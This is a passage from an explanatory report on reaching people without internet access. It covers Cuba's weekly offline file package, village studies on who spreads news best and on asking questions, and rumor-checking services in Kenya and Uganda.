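Cubans developed a much larger offline library, the *paquete semanal*, or weekly package. Each week's edition is about a terabyte of films, series, music, apps, magazines, news and classified advertisements, which people pass around on hard drives and USB sticks. The package took shape between about 2008 and 2011, when very few Cubans could get online. Dye, Nemer and colleagues interviewed 53 people in Havana between 2015 and 2017, including one of the compilers. Their paper, *El Paquete Semanal*, estimated that three million of Cuba's roughly 11 million people used the package.

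At the top of the supply chain, a few studios compile the package. Dye and colleagues counted three, and Weird Economies' *Cuban creativity* (2021) names two. The studios collect files from people with good internet connections, often at state workplaces or universities. One compiler also recorded foreign television with a satellite dish hidden in a fake water tank on the roof. Regional distributors buy the collection and rearrange it for local tastes. Couriers and small shops, known as *paqueteros*, sell it to the public. A studio partner flew to Santiago de Cuba every week with hard drives, and bus and taxi drivers took copies to other provinces.

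In early 2021, a courier charged about 75 pesos to leave a full drive at someone's home for a few hours, up from 50 pesos before that January's currency reform. Weird Economies converts 75 pesos to $3 at the official rate, but the price was closer to $1.20 at the street rate it quotes. Customers who didn't want the whole drive could buy a single episode of a series at a shop for 3 pesos, up from 1. Many people copied files from friends for free. One office worker and his colleagues each put in 15 pesos a month and shared a copy over the office network.

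Moving a terabyte of files on a hard drive by 12-hour overnight bus is equivalent to a connection of about 185 megabits per second, far faster than anything most Cubans could buy. But news in a weekly package is on average three or four days old before it leaves the studio. Regional distributors reduced this delay by taking updates six days a week. Fresh material sold for more, and OnCuba News' *Challenging Time Warp Cuba* gives the price at the beginning of the week as about $3. Many couriers charged less toward the end of the week.

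A weekly delay matters little for a soap opera or a used refrigerator. Compilers copied all of Revolico, a classified advertising site, into each package. Cubans without internet access asked a friend to post their advertisements. Buyers could not reply through the offline copy, so they phoned the seller.

The compiler whom Dye's team interviewed checked each edition to make sure there was "no pornography or anti-government stuff". Köhn (2019) argues in *Unpacking El Paquete* that the state largely tolerated the package as long as compilers censored themselves. The government also issued a rival collection called Mochila, or backpack. Later distributors made their own cuts. One with many religious customers removed whatever he considered obscene or contrary to Christian belief. Customers could change suppliers, but they could not easily find out what was missing from every version. Someone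 who relied on the package for news would have learned a good deal about the rest of the world but much less about opposition to their own government.

Cubans got mobile data in 2018, and part of the package's business moved online. By 2021, almost all the Cuban video makers who had first found an audience through the package had left for the internet, and advertisers were following. Mass emigration came next, and Köhn says in *Steffen Köhn on his book, Island in the Net* (Hoffmann and Köhn, 2026) that many of the skilled young people who ran Cuba's improvised networks have gone abroad. He still spoke of the package in the present tense in February 2026, but there seems to be no recent count of its users.

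Getting online has since become harder again. Freedom House's *Cuba* reports that in May 2025 the state phone company limited ordinary data plans and priced extra data above the monthly minimum wage. elTOQUE's *This Is How Internet Is Being Rationed in Cuba* describes a town where power cuts meant people could connect mainly during three periods a day. These conditions should favor files that people can copy once and keep, although the shops that copy them need electricity too.

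### Asking villagers who spreads news

Word of mouth needs no equipment, but its reach depends on where the news starts. Seeding means giving information to a few chosen people so that they spread it. Other people may spread it further than the obvious choices, who are leaders and people with many friends. Suppose that everyone who hears some news has a one-half chance of passing it to each friend, and that it travels two steps. A woman with four friends who know nobody else will reach two people on average. A man with two friends, each of whom has five others, will reach an average of one of his own friends and 2.5 of theirs, or 3.5 people in all.

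Mapping a village's friendships to find the people who can spread news widely is slow and expensive, but villagers may already know who they are. For *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2014), the economist Abhijit Banerjee and his colleagues asked residents of 33 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka whom they would tell if they wanted everyone to hear about a fair or a new loan. Researchers had already recorded who was connected to whom in these villages, and the people residents named tended to be well placed in the network to spread news. Villagers can identify them without knowing the whole network, by noticing whose news keeps reaching them.

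Most of the nominated villagers were not leaders. About 4 percent of villagers were nominated and 12 percent were leaders, but only 1 percent were both. A microfinance lender in the area had been introducing its loans through leaders because it assumed they were well connected.

Banerjee's team then ran two trials, published in 2019. In 213 Karnataka villages, they told a few people about a free phone call that gave callers a chance to win a prize. Villages produced about 12 calls on average when the team told nominees, eight when it told people chosen at random and seven when it told village elders. The second trial, in 521 villages in the state of Haryana, was closer to the problem of the woman with two infants. Selected residents received reminders about monthly vaccination sessions to pass on. About 22 percent more children were vaccinated each month where these residents were nominees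 than where they were chosen at random.

This changed what parents did and required only a few questions and some phone messages. The result applies to news that is short and hard to garble. In the 2014 paper's model, nobody doubts what they hear, and Banerjee's team acknowledged that nominees might love to talk but be unreliable. If an aid organization relied on them to pass on the dose of a medicine, a wrong dose could spread as efficiently as the right one.

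### When asking a question is embarrassing

More complicated news raises another problem, because people who don't understand it have to ask. In November 2016 the Indian government abruptly canceled the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes that made up most of the country's cash, then changed the rules for exchanging them dozens of times over the following weeks. Banerjee and three other economists used the confusion for an experiment in more than 200 villages in the state of Odisha, which they describe in *When Less Is More*. In each village, they gave leaflets explaining the rules either to every household or to only five. In half of each group of villages, they also made public who had received them.

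When nobody knew who had been told, giving leaflets to everyone worked better than giving them to only five households. When it was public knowledge who had been told, villagers talked more about the rules, knew them better and made better decisions if only five households had received leaflets. To test decisions, the researchers offered people a choice between an old 500-rupee note, which banks were still accepting for deposit, and a promise of a smaller sum in a few days. People who understood the rules had good reason to take the note.

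The economists explain this by what a question reveals about the person asking it. If everybody knows that only five households have a leaflet, a neighbor can ask about the rules without embarrassment, since nobody expects them to know. If everybody knows that every household has one, asking shows that the person either didn't read it or didn't understand it, so some people would rather stay confused than ask. Asking is less revealing when leaflets go to every household without an announcement, because the person might not have received one.

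In a hypothetical village of 50 households, 40 percent can understand the leaflet unaided. If everyone gets it and nobody dares to ask about it, 20 households understand the rules. If only five households get it, two understand it unaided. If each of those two explains it to 12 neighbors who come to ask, 26 households will understand. The advantage of giving it to fewer households disappears if the neighbors don't come, or if the leaflet is so simple that 90 percent can understand it alone.

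A loudspeaker announcement resembles the arrangement that did worst, because everyone knows that everyone has heard it. That does no harm when the message is just that a vaccination session is on Tuesday. For quarantine or asylum rules, an organization might do better to announce the names of a few people who can explain them. The evidence that embarrassment kept people quiet is indirect, because the researchers observed how much people talked and learned, not why they kept quiet. The findings may also not apply in a refugee camp full of strangers, since neighbors in an Odisha village may know one another well.

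### Checking rumors on request

People may also need to ask about a claim that nobody nearby can settle. In 2012 and early 2013, fighting between Pokomo farmers and Orma herders in Kenya's Tana Delta killed more than 100 people, and rumors of coming attacks made both sides more afraid. In response, the Sentinel Project, a Canadian nonprofit that works to prevent mass atrocities, set up a service called Una Hakika (Swahili for "Are you sure?"). The nonprofit later helped start a similar service, Hagiga Wahid ("one truth" in Juba Arabic), for South Sudanese refugees in Uganda's Rhino Camp.

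Both services work in much the same way. People who hear a rumor can text, call or tell a trained volunteer, so they don't need a phone to take part. Staff record where the rumor is circulating and judge how much harm it could do. They ask people who should know, such as volunteers near the supposed event, police, local officials and aid agencies, and compare the answers. They then tell the person who asked what they found, and may send the answer to other subscribers or have volunteers spread it. Internews also answered refugees' rumors in Greece, but it chose five a week and answered them in a newsletter.

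How long it takes to check a rumor depends mostly on who has the facts. A volunteer may be able to see within the hour whether a herder's cattle are in a farmer's field. If the rumor is that food rations will be cut, an agency may take days to reply, and it may not have decided yet. If ten people have heard a rumor and the number doubles every hour, 640 have heard it after six hours. By then, replying only to the person who reported it does little good. But a message to every subscriber also spreads the rumor to people who had never heard it, and in a tense area some may remember the threat and forget the denial. Staff therefore have to decide case by case how widely to answer.

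The evidence that these services reduce false belief or violence is weak. Evaluations have relied mainly on surveys and interviews about whether people knew the service, trusted it and thought it had calmed tensions. People who use a service and like its volunteers are likely to say it helps. Una Hakika also began after the worst of the killing was over, so the quieter years that followed can't show that it prevented further killing. Outbreaks of violence often subside anyway, and the police presence and local peace talks changed at the same time.

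There seems to be no published trial in which either service started in randomly chosen villages and researchers compared them with villages still waiting for it. Researchers could ask people in both groups whether they believed recent rumors that staff had already confirmed or disproved. More belief in the true rumors would matter as much as less belief in the false ones, because some attacks are real and a service that taught people to doubt every warning would put them in danger.

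### Which channel suits which need

The channels that reach offline people have different strengths, so the best choice depends on what somebody needs to know.

| Need | Channels that suit it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stable reference facts, such as how measles spreads | Offline library; recorded messages for people who can't read | Nobody may look up what they wrongly think they know |
| Urgent local news, such as a storm or a changed clinic day | Radio; phone calls; villagers whom others name as good at spreading news | A mistake spreads as fast as the truth |
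| Contested claims, such as a rumored attack or a feared treatment | A trusted person who can take questions; a rumor-checking service | Checking takes time, and the source may withhold the answer |
| Private questions, such as contraception or debt | Offline library with anonymous use; a voice line on the caller's own phone | People may not find, or look for, the fact they need |

For stable facts, a library has an advantage over a radio series because people can return to it when a question arises. A nurse who sees one case of a rare illness a year won't remember a broadcast from months earlier. Where few people read well, the library still helps if a teacher or health worker uses it for others, as the Malawian students did for their friends.

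Urgent news has to spread quickly, and it is usually a sentence or two that people can repeat accurately. Well-chosen neighbors can pass it on to households that have no radio or weren't listening. A clinic that changes its vaccination day could tell the radio station, put up a new poster and call five residents nominated by others, all in one morning. If the three messages differ, the clinic will confuse people.

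Contested claims are the hardest to correct. A person who fears that a hospital kills its patients has even less reason to consult a library than the Malawian students had to check their beliefs about HIV. That person will probably believe only someone they already trust, or a neighbor who went to the hospital and came back alive.

Trusted neighbors are a poor choice for private questions, and the villager who spreads news best may be the worst choice. In Malawi, where same-sex relationships are illegal, students with fewer friends spent more time than others reading about gender and sexual diversity. Anonymous usernames made this possible. A library on a shared school server offers more privacy than a voice line or a borrowed phone if whoever sets it up chooses not to record who opens which page. Readers may never open the page that matters most, so a school could also put the few facts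 that students most often get wrong on the library's first screen.
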